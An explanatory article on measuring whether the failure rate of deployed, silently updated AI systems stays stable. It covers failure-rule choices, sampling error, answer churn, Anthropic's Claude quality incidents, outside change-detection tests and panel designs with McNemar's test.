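# Measuring whether the failure rate of a deployed, continuously updated AI system is stable

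## What a failure rate is and what it means for it to be stable

The failure rate of an AI system is the share of a defined set of its uses in which the output counts as a failure under a stated rule. Researchers, regulators and buyers use such rates to judge chatbots, search assistants and other products built on large language models. A rate measured in March is of limited use in June if the product has changed in between. Companies replace the model, rewrite its hidden instructions, adjust the filters around it and change how it searches the web, sometimes without notice and under the same product name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how rarely outsiders can connect a published test result to the system that users get.

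Between 21 August and 2 October 2023, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European organisations that investigate algorithms, asked Bing Chat (Microsoft's search chatbot, now called Copilot) questions about elections. Their report, *Generative AI and elections* (2023), states that the probability of a factually wrong answer "remained constant". It also makes a claim about the cause by calling the problem systemic.

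The probability remained constant only if the chatbot was as likely to err on comparable questions at the end of the period as at the start. To know this, the auditors must have kept the mix of questions and the grading the same, and collected enough answers each week to detect a change large enough to matter. Calling the errors "systemic" also implies that they come from the way the chatbot is built, which a steady measured error rate does not establish by itself.

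### The four parts of a failure rate

A percentage becomes a failure rate once the evaluator has fixed a failure rule, a denominator, a population of uses and a period.

The failure rule decides which outputs count as failures. Romano, Angius and colleagues (2024), in *A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers*, who published the Bing Chat data, sorted the answers into three exclusive classes. Any factual error, plausible or absurd, put an answer in the error class. Of the rest, an answer counted as evasive if the chatbot refused, answered a different question, objected to the question, or added a disclaimer that the information might be incomplete. Whatever remained was accurate. Of 1,374 labelled answers, 420 contained errors, 538 were evasive and 416 were accurate. The failure rate then depends on what the evaluator does with the evasive ones:

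| Treatment of evasive answers | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, and kept in the denominator | 420 / 1,374 | 31% |
| Left out of the count altogether | 420 / 836 | 50% |
| Failures | 958 / 1,374 | 70% |

None of these is the correct figure. A refusal is a failure for a voter who wants the date of the election, and probably a success when the voter asks whom to vote for. The 70% also includes some answers that merely carried a disclaimer. The choice of figure matters for stability because it affects the trend as well as the level. If an update turned 100 of the wrong answers into refusals, the 31% would fall to 23% and the 50% to 43%, but the 70% would not change.

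Strictness about format can have the same effect. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared successive OpenAI models on a test of exact instruction-following. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate rose by 3.9 percentage points under strict scoring, but by 0.04 points when the same stored answers were scored loosely, which allows small differences in format.

The definition of the denominator also has to cover requests that get no usable answer. Xu and Wu exclude connection errors and report them separately. They count refusals, truncated replies and unreadable formats as failures, reasoning that a program that cannot read a reply is no better off than one that receives a wrong answer.

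A failure rate also has a population of uses, the set of cases it is supposed to describe. *New Report*, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduces its guidance, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a test from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The same distinction applies to failure rates. The Bing Chat auditors worked with political scientists and journalists to write questions that voters would plausibly type, and left the chatbot on its default setting. Their 31% rate describes those questions on that setting, and describes German and Swiss voters' real queries only as far as the questions resemble them.

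The period matters because every measured rate is an average over time. A rate of 31% over six weeks could mean that the system failed 31% of the time throughout, or that its failure rate rose from 20% to 42%.

### What can move the rate

Let the uses of a system fall into types, such as questions about candidates, polls or voting procedure. The true failure rate at time $t$ is

$$F(t) = \sum_k w_k(t)\; p_k(M_t, C_t)$$

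where $w_k(t)$ is the share of uses that belong to type $k$ at that time, and $p_k$ is the chance of failure on that type. That chance depends on the model $M_t$, understood here to include its instructions and filters, and on the retrieval corpus $C_t$, the documents or web pages that the system searches when it composes an answer.

The overall failure rate can change just because the mix of inputs changes. In the Bing Chat data, 37% of the German answers contained errors, compared with 24% of the French and 20% of the English. The overall rate was 31% because German made up 58% of the sample. If the auditors had labelled equal numbers of answers in each language, and each language's error rate had stayed the same, they would have reported 27%.

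An evaluator can't observe $F(t)$ directly, only the rate at which a grader, who may be a person or a model, marks outputs as failures. If the true failure rate is 30% and the grader raises no false alarms but misses one failure in ten, the observed rate is 27%. If the grader later misses one in five, the observed rate drops to 24% even though the system hasn't changed. The observed rate can therefore change because of the mix of questions, the model, the corpus or the grader.

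Changes in the model and changes in the questions users ask can also cancel each other out. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with a failure rate of 10%, and half are hard, with a failure rate of 50%. The overall rate is 30%. The company then improves the model, and the rates fall to 5% and 45%. Users respond by asking more of the hard questions, until these make up 62.5% of the total. The overall rate is still 30%, though the system has become better at both kinds of question.

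### Two definitions of a stationary rate

In the strict sense, a failure rate is stationary over a period if its true value is the same at every moment in it:

$$F(t) = \theta \quad \text{for all } t \text{ in the period.}$$

For a product whose users and sources change daily this is almost certainly false to some decimal place. It is still useful as a reference point, since it allows an evaluator to calculate how much variation chance alone would produce. The definition that a real system might satisfy allows a tolerance $\delta$:

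$$\max F(t) - \min F(t) < \delta .$$

A rate that varies between 29% and 33% is stationary with a tolerance of five points but not with a tolerance of two. The tolerance $\delta$ has to come from a judgement about how large a change would matter to the people who rely on the system, not from statistics, and the evaluator should choose it before seeing the data. There is little agreed practice for making this choice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on expert workshops and a literature review, lists baselines and thresholds for deviation among the gaps in the field.

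A rate can fail to be stationary in several ways. Drift is a gradual change in the true rate in either direction, say from 30% to 36% over half a year. A step change is a sudden shift in the true rate, often at an update. In a cycle, the true rate rises and falls on a regular schedule and returns to its starting level. Random scatter, by contrast, is variation in the measured rate around a true rate that stays constant.

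Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, found cycles in the performance of a model that was supposed to be fixed. They tested a snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning one version of the model that software can call by name. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, they gave it the same physics problem ten times every three hours and scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.632, with no significant upward or downward trend. But periodic components, consistent with a daily rhythm that differs across the week, accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, with a swing of 0.14 between peak and trough.

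This pattern comes from testing one model on one problem, and its cause is unknown. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers use less computation when their servers are busy. If the pattern is real, the score was not strictly stationary from hour to hour, although its weekly average barely changed. Whether such a system counts as stable depends on the period the evaluator averages over.

### How far chance moves the observed rate

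Scatter arises because an evaluator grades a sample of answers and not all of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger unseen set. The standard error measures how far the observed rate typically falls from the true one. When each answer either fails or does not, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate and $n$ the number of independent answers. A 95% confidence interval runs from $\hat p - 1.96\,SE$ to $\hat p + 1.96\,SE$. For the Bing Chat errors, $\hat p$ is 420/1,374, or 0.306. The standard error is 0.0124 and the interval runs from 28.1% to 33.0%. If the auditors could repeat the whole exercise many times under the same conditions, about 95 in every 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

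That interval is probably too narrow. The formula assumes 1,374 independent answers, but these came from 597 prompts, which the auditors generated by filling in the names of parties, candidates and topics in 55 templates. Answers to near-identical questions tend to succeed or fail together, so each additional answer provides less information than an answer to a new question would. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation among answers from the same group. On three public tests, the clustered standard error was 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the simple one. If the factor for Bing Chat were three, the interval would run from about 23% to 38%.

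The formula is also less reliable in small samples because it assumes that the observed rate follows a bell curve. *Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of language-model tests, advises against using that approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

The uncertainty in a measured failure rate also depends on the choice of population. If the evaluator wants the failure rate on exactly the questions asked, the only uncertainty comes from the system's inconsistency from one attempt to the next. NIST's staff found that the usual formula gives an unnecessarily wide interval in this case. For a claim about similar questions in general, the evaluator also has to include the uncertainty from the selection of questions.

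Suppose the true failure rate is always 30% and an auditor grades 100 independent answers each week. The standard error is 4.6 points, so weekly figures from 21% to 39% are unremarkable, and an apparent jump of ten points from one week to the next could easily be chance. The same scatter would also hide a real rise from 27% to 33%. With weekly samples of this size, the lack of a visible trend is only weak evidence that the rate remained constant.

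### A constant rate with different failures

A system that fails 30% of 1,000 questions might have fixed faults and fail the same 300 every time, or it might have random faults and, for example, a 30% chance of failing each question on every attempt. Running the random system twice without changing it would produce about 210 questions that passed and then failed, and about 210 that failed and then passed.

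Bing Chat's answers showed a good deal of this randomness. The auditors asked it thirteen times, in German, which candidates were running in the state of Hesse. It named outdated candidates on 21 August, the right ones on 24 August and other outdated ones a week later. It answered correctly about one time in five over the whole period.

The chance of failure on individual questions can also shift while the total hardly moves. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Xu and Wu, 2026) calls the extent of these shifts churn, as distinct from the net change. To measure churn properly, an evaluator has to ask each question many times. Xu and Wu asked each question 50 times per model, and counted it as changed only if its chance of success had moved by at least 20 percentage points and by more than chance would explain. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy on a test of graduate-level knowledge rose by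 1.4 points, while 7.6% of the questions became reliably easier for the model and 4.4% reliably harder. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random, their procedure found almost no changed questions, so noise is unlikely to explain the changes.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found a closer balance between improvement and deterioration in two small models from Meta. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the failure rate on 2,000 exam questions fell from 63.0% to 61.4%, while 11.0% of the questions improved and 10.3% deteriorated. With ten attempts per question, this measurement is rougher than Xu and Wu's, and for a second pair of models the number of deteriorated questions was no greater than shuffled labels could produce. Both studies also compared named versions on public tests, and an unannounced update to a chatbot might rearrange its failures more or less than that. The Llama changes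 differed by subject, with more questions improving than deteriorating in economics, law and psychology, and the reverse in physics. A physics student who switched to the new version because of its better overall score would therefore have got a model that did worse in physics.

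## What changes in a deployed AI system, and how outsiders can tell

Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes a company can make to a deployed system into three layers. The model layer is the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The system layer is the software around the weights, such as the instructions, filters and search tools. The surface layer covers differences between the places where people use the same model, such as a chatbot and an API (the interface through which other programs call it). A change at any layer is a silent update if it materially affects what users get and the company does not disclose it.

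### The layers under one product name

The weights change when a company trains a model further or replaces it. A company can also save memory and money by storing the same weights at lower numerical precision, which is called quantization and may alter the model's answers. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, served OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4. Its rival Groq offered the same weights without disclosing their precision.

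Even identical weights can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round their intermediate results, so the order of additions matters. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ yields 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 yields 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the arithmetic, so one user's answer may depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. Moving to different chips can have a similar effect.

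In the system layer, the quickest thing to change is the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, ran with a tampered or faulty system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other. A company can also change the reasoning effort, which determines how long the model works on a problem before it answers; the caching software, which stores earlier parts of a conversation so that the model need not process them again; and the router, which sends each request to a particular model or server.

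Safety filters can differ between sellers of the same model. Microsoft's Azure service turns on a content filter by default for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, while OpenAI's own API has no such filter. Unlike the other layers, search and retrieval can change without any action by the company, because the pages the model reads change every day. The company may also replace its search engine or let the model read more pages.

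### Aliases and snapshots

Developers who call a model through an API can name either a fixed snapshot or an alias, a pointer that the provider can redirect from one version to another. Google Cloud states that its auto-updated alias for a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias gpt-5.6 pointed to the model gpt-5.6-sol. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases in nineteen months behind a single DeepSeek alias, deepseek-chat. An alias can also point to different versions on different platforms at the same time. In the documentation for its coding assistant, Claude Code, Anthropic lists "opus" as Opus 5.5 on Google's cloud platform and as Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's.

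Evaluators can't reliably tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic used to put a date in its snapshot names, so the undated claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias. It dropped the dates starting with the next generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. Evaluators have to look up which kind a name is and record it with the results.

A model snapshot does not fix every part of a deployed system. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID never change, but adds that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking the next word) may. It says that if a stable model starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is "the most likely cause".

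Anthropic was more confident in April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a comment that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) preserved on his blog. Clinton may have been right about Claude 3, but sixteen months later faults appeared in the software he had described as the same on every server.

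### Anthropic's accounts of 2025 and 2026

In August and early September 2025, users again complained about Claude's answers. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs on 9 September. By the time the company published a full postmortem eight days later, it had found three. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises them. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. A wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of two models for four days and a third for nine. A bug in the compiler, which translates the model's code for those chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of chip, and each bug produced different symptoms on different kinds.

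The company wrote that its own evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). One reason it gave is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the finished task can miss them. Another is that privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the bugs appeared.

The second episode concerned Claude Code. Complaints went on for six weeks in spring 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

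| Change | In effect | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same two models who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

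Anthropic made the first change because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's internal tests, medium effort performed slightly worse but was much faster. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product, so this update was not silent. Most users kept the new default, and many found the tool less intelligent.

The second change was meant to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the model can refer back to why it made an earlier edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour's break, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn of that session. The model became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their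 usage limits sooner than expected.

The third change came with Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor. A new line in the system prompt limited the text between the model's actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100 words. Together with other prompt changes, these limits made the model's code worse.

The three changes affected different users at different times. A user who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle had no trouble until 16 April. A colleague who kept the default effort and left sessions idle over long lunch breaks had two problems at once in late March, then a few days without either in mid-April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the three changes as overlapping, but only the first two were ever in effect together, and none was in effect from 11 to 15 April. The pooled complaints would have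 shown a broad, inconsistent decline with no obvious starting date. Anthropic began to investigate in early March and at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

Averaging also hides a fault that is confined to a few sessions. Suppose one session in ten resumes after a long break, and the fault raises the failure rate in those sessions from 30% to 50%. The overall rate rises by only two percentage points, although the affected users see a much worse product.

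Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, for reasons that varied by problem. The deletion bug occurred only after a session had been idle, so tests that ran each task straight through never triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also masked it. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Many employees were also using a different build from the public one. Human and automated code review missed the bug, as did several kinds of test, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

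Anthropic had tested the new system prompt instruction for several weeks, but on too narrow a set of evaluations, and found no decline. During the investigation, it used a broader set and removed lines of the prompt one at a time to isolate the effect of each. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

A drop of that size is hard to distinguish from chance. If each version fails about 30% of the time on 500 independent tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is 2.9 percentage points. A company that runs more evaluations is also more likely to see such a drop in one of them by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models dropped by the same amount, but Anthropic doesn't report the number of tasks or a margin of error.

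The 2025 bugs affected both the API and the chatbot, so an outsider could have noticed them through either. Anthropic says the 2026 episode did not affect the API. A researcher monitoring Claude through the API that April would have correctly reported no change, while people using the same models in Claude Code had a worse product.

### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders cannot inspect these layers, but they can test whether a model's output has changed. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually for between 5 and 20 tokens. These numbers carry much more information than the chosen token alone, and Chauvin and colleagues built a test on them:

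1. Send the prompt "x" and request one token of output with its log probabilities. Repeat this $N$ times.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. For each token $i$, calculate its average log probability in the first set of replies, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and in the second, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. If a reply does not list a token, use the lowest value in that reply.
4. Average the absolute differences over all $n$ tokens that appeared:

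$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

5. Mix the $2N$ replies, split them at random into two equal groups, and calculate $S$ again. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which $S$ is at least as large as the real one.

The random splits are necessary because log probabilities vary between requests even when nobody has changed the model. A check for identical values would constantly raise false alarms.

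To measure the test's power, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five open-weight models, some with only one step of extra training. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. With ten replies on each side of the comparison, their test reached 0.915. Comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and comparing the text of longer answers reached 0.670. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so the test's overall advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain.

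At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with the new test, $146 with the text comparison and $332 with the algebra questions. The new test also detected much smaller changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions required the removal of one in sixteen and the text comparison one in two. All five models tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the tests' ability to detect changes might differ for the largest commercial models.

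Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (models as offered by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They compared each run of 24 replies with the next, and flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Under this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. Each run covers a full day, so the comparison would average out daily cycles like those Tschisgale and Wulff found.

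No one outside the providers knows how many of the 37 apparent changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the companies. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The test can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. It also works only where the API returns log probabilities, which was the case for 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

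A newer method needs only the output tokens. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, as low as the API allows. For most prompts, the model then gives the same first token every time, even after a small change to its weights. For a border input, a change that small can affect which of the tied tokens the model gives.

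A two-token example shows how sharp the effect is. If the model's raw scores for the two tokens differ by $d$, it picks the higher-scoring one with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Let $T$ be 0.01. If an update moves $d$ from 0 to 0.01, $p$ jumps from 50% to 73%, which a few dozen repetitions can reveal. If $d$ was 1 to begin with, the same update leaves $p$ at practically 100%. The paper proves a general version: as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit at a tie and vanishes everywhere else.

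The method finds border inputs by sending many random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial APIs the researchers tested. The evaluator samples these prompts repeatedly to get a baseline, then samples them again later to see whether the mix of answers has changed. On the same collection of altered models, the method performed about as well as the best log-probability tests and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses output text alone. The researchers also tried it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

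Both methods send short prompts in fresh conversations, so neither would have triggered the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour's break, even if someone had found a way to run them inside the product.

### What companies disclose

Outside detection would matter less if companies published a record of their changes. Abraham and Bucknall checked whether they do in their Silent Updates Scorecard of August 2026. They used public documents and APIs to answer 29 questions about each of nine model developers and a shorter set about each of seven hosting companies. The developers averaged 44.4% of the available points, with totals ranging from 8 (Meta) to 23 (OpenAI) out of 37.

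All nine developers offer version names of some kind, but only two publish a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. Eight keep a changelog, which is more likely to cover launches and prices than changes in an existing model's behaviour. None of the seven developers that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses. No developer lets outsiders confirm that the model answering their requests is the one in its published safety evaluation, though Anthropic comes closest by naming the snapshot it evaluated.

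Among the hosts, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision of each model. Replicate labels every deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that the files are identical. Both practices suggest that other hosts could disclose this information but choose not to. Evaluators also face a legal obstacle, because the terms of service of six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

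One person assigned all the scores. A co-author then checked whether the cited evidence supported them but did not score the companies independently, so how closely two raters would agree is unknown. The totals also depend on how the questions weight different kinds of disclosure. The finding that no developer lets outsiders match a served model to its evaluation is more reliable, because one counterexample would refute it and the researchers looked for one and found none. The scorecard measures disclosure, so a company with a low score may still rarely change its models.

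### A changed system and a changed failure rate

A detector can show that a system's output has changed, but that doesn't necessarily mean the system fails more often, which is what an evaluator wants to know. One of the 37 suspected changes, at the provider Chutes, altered the tokens but not their probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues think it was a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. A method sensitive enough to detect one step of extra training will also flag updates that make no practical difference.

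Testing the tasks that matter measures the failure rate more directly but makes changes harder to detect. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, asked Claude models to write code and ran each prompt three to five times. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they took as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. Chance could explain the difference just as well, because a model that gets such a function right 80% of the time will pass three runs out of three about half the time and can easily fail the next day.

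An alarm from a detector is a good reason to measure the failure rate again, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the old figure still holds. A search assistant can start giving the wrong polling date because an outdated page has risen in the search results, even if its model hasn't changed. Its failure rate can also rise because users ask more of the questions it always handled badly. A monitor that sends the letter "x" to the model would detect neither problem.

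## Choosing which questions to ask, how often and when

The evaluator has to question the system and count its failures, either on a regular schedule or after a detector raises an alarm. The choice of questions can decide the result, as it did in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

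All 500 numbers in that test were prime. Critics then tested both snapshots on 500 composite numbers and reported the results in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. The March snapshot almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June snapshot almost always answered that it was composite. In most cases, neither did the divisions needed to check. Because the original test used only primes, the change in the model's usual guess looked like a loss of ability.

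Chen and colleagues later tested a balanced set of 1,000 numbers, and accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. If each snapshot's accuracy on primes was the same as before, the March snapshot recognised about 70% of the composites and the June one nearly all of them. The March snapshot therefore did better than it would have by giving the same answer every time, contrary to what the critics had found. The critics' composites may have been harder, because they excluded every number with a factor below 30.

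Part of the drop occurred because the June snapshot often skipped step-by-step reasoning even when the prompt asked for it. On a related task, counting "happy numbers" (a property that depends on repeatedly summing the squares of a number's digits), the request to reason raised accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March but by only 3.2 in June. The critics reproduced the missing reasoning on the prime numbers. They concluded that OpenAI's fine-tuning, a late stage of training that takes little compute and is done often, had changed the model's behaviour, and that the study gave no evidence of lost capability. This distinction matters for diagnosing the cause, but the failure rate still changed for users who kept the same prompt and relied on the answers.

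The study's programming test raised the same issue. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the success rate instead rose from 52% for the earlier snapshot to 70% for the June one.

### Fixed, fresh and rotating questions

An evaluator who measures in waves, or repeated rounds, can ask the same questions every time (a fixed panel), draw new ones each time by the same rule (a fresh sample), or replace part of the set in each wave (a rotating panel). Survey statisticians have long faced the same choice with households. Kolenikov and Angeles (2006), in *On Reuse of Clusters in Repeated Studies*, give a formula that covers all three designs. For a failure rate $p$ and $n$ questions per wave, the variance of the measured change is

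$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_2-\hat p_1)=\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}\,(1-\pi\rho)$$

where $\pi$ is the share of questions kept from the previous wave and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results on the same question in the two waves. For a fresh sample $\pi$ is 0, which leaves $2p(1-p)/n$. For a fixed panel $\pi$ is 1, and the variance shrinks by the factor $1-\rho$. With a failure rate of 30%, 500 questions and a correlation of 0.7, the designs compare as follows:

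| Design | Change it estimates | Standard error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel | On these particular questions | 1.6 points | Questions leak, go out of date or get patched |
| Rotating panel, three quarters kept | On the wider set of questions, with some reuse | 2.0 points | Needs a steady supply of comparable new questions |
| Fresh sample | On the wider set of questions | 2.9 points | Each sample differs in difficulty |

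To match the precision of the fixed panel, the fresh sample would need about 1,670 questions per wave.

The advantage depends on $\rho$. If an unchanged system always fails some questions and never fails the others, $\rho$ is 1 and the panel shows no spurious change. If it has the same 30% chance of failing every question on each attempt, $\rho$ is 0 and reusing the questions doesn't help. A value of 0.7 is realistic for some tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each, and found that the correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model.

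A fixed panel is also good for dating a sudden change. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports a test of OpenAI models over 18 months, using identical prompts and questions about band gap, an electronic property of materials. GPT-4o's typical error differed from its long-run average by up to 43%, which the researchers traced to a change in the service on 20 November 2024. The other models varied by 9% to 19%, but without a margin of error it is hard to tell how much of that was chance. The researchers also excluded any question whose ten answers were all unreadable, so an update that made more answers unreadable could have improved the score.

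The weaknesses of a fixed panel grow with time. Questions that have been published or sent to a company's servers can end up in training data. The correct answer to a question about a candidate or a law may change, and people may stop asking the question. A company can also fix the answers to the exact questions that auditors have reported, which is a concern in the follow-up to the Bing Chat audit. The measured failure rate then falls while the system keeps failing on similar questions.

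A fresh sample avoids these problems, but it makes it hard to tell a worse system from a harder set of questions. The standard error accounts for differences in difficulty only if the questions are drawn the same way each time. If a new team writes the questions, or the old team has learned what makes the system fail, the difficulty may shift by more than the standard error allows for.

Cantwell's *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys* describes rotation as a compromise between keeping the whole sample and drawing an independent one each time. The US Current Population Survey, which produces the unemployment rate, interviews each household monthly for four months, pauses for eight, and then interviews it for another four. In any month, three quarters of the sample also took part the month before.

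An evaluator with a rotating panel can further reduce the standard error of the estimated change by giving the retained questions more weight. In the example above, they make up 75% of the sample but should get 91% of the weight, which lowers the standard error from 2.0 to 1.7 points. But the extra weight makes the estimate more vulnerable to leaks and patches.

Rotation also provides a check for those, because in each wave the evaluator can compare the failure rate on old questions with the rate on new ones. If the system fails much less often on the old questions, the company may have trained on them or patched them. With 375 old and 125 new questions, the standard error of the difference is 4.7 percentage points, so a moderate leak will only be detectable over several waves.

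*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends testing every update on both a persistent set of questions and a fresh one. A monitor with limited money can do this by using a fixed panel of questions to detect change and a smaller fresh sample to check that the panel still represents the wider set.

### Counting the answers that flip

When the evaluator reuses questions, the ones that pass in both waves or fail in both say nothing about the direction of change. The evidence is in the flips. Let $b$ be the number of questions that passed in the first wave and failed in the second, and $c$ the number that did the opposite. The statistician Quinn McNemar proposed a test in 1947 that uses only these two counts:

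$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the true failure rate has not changed, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty.

Suppose 40 of 500 questions go from pass to fail and 23 go from fail to pass. There are 17 more failures, so the failure rate has risen by 3.4 points. The statistic is 4.6, which is significant at the 5% level. If each test had used a fresh sample of questions, the same rise would be only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance.

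*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models that engineers have compressed or sped up. Its version treats each flip as a coin toss and calculates the exact probability of getting at least $b$ failures among the $b+c$ flips, so it also works when there are few flips. It detects only deterioration, so an evaluator who wants to detect a change in either direction needs the two-sided version. A compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.79 points less accurate than the original over several tests, and the probability of a result this lopsided by chance was about 0.00002.

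Kübler and colleagues show that when the true rate has not changed, the variance of the measured change is the share of questions that flip, divided by $n$. This agrees with the panel formula, because the expected flip share is

$$f = 2p(1-p)(1-\rho).$$

At a failure rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.7, $f$ is 12.6%, or 63 questions out of 500. If about half of these flip in each direction, the overall rate stays about the same. Up to 60% of the answers could in principle flip without changing the rate, if all 150 failures became passes and 150 of the passes became failures.

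Chen and colleagues found churn of this kind between the 2023 snapshots. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of these changes may not be flips between right and wrong, because a model can also replace one wrong answer with another.

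Researchers who study updates use the term "negative flip" for a right answer that becomes wrong after an update. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips where an update brought a smaller overall improvement. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as a share of the answers that were right before the update. In the example with 40 new failures, this rate is 11%, because 350 answers were right before the update. As a share of all questions, the same failures are 8%, so evaluators need to state which denominator they use.

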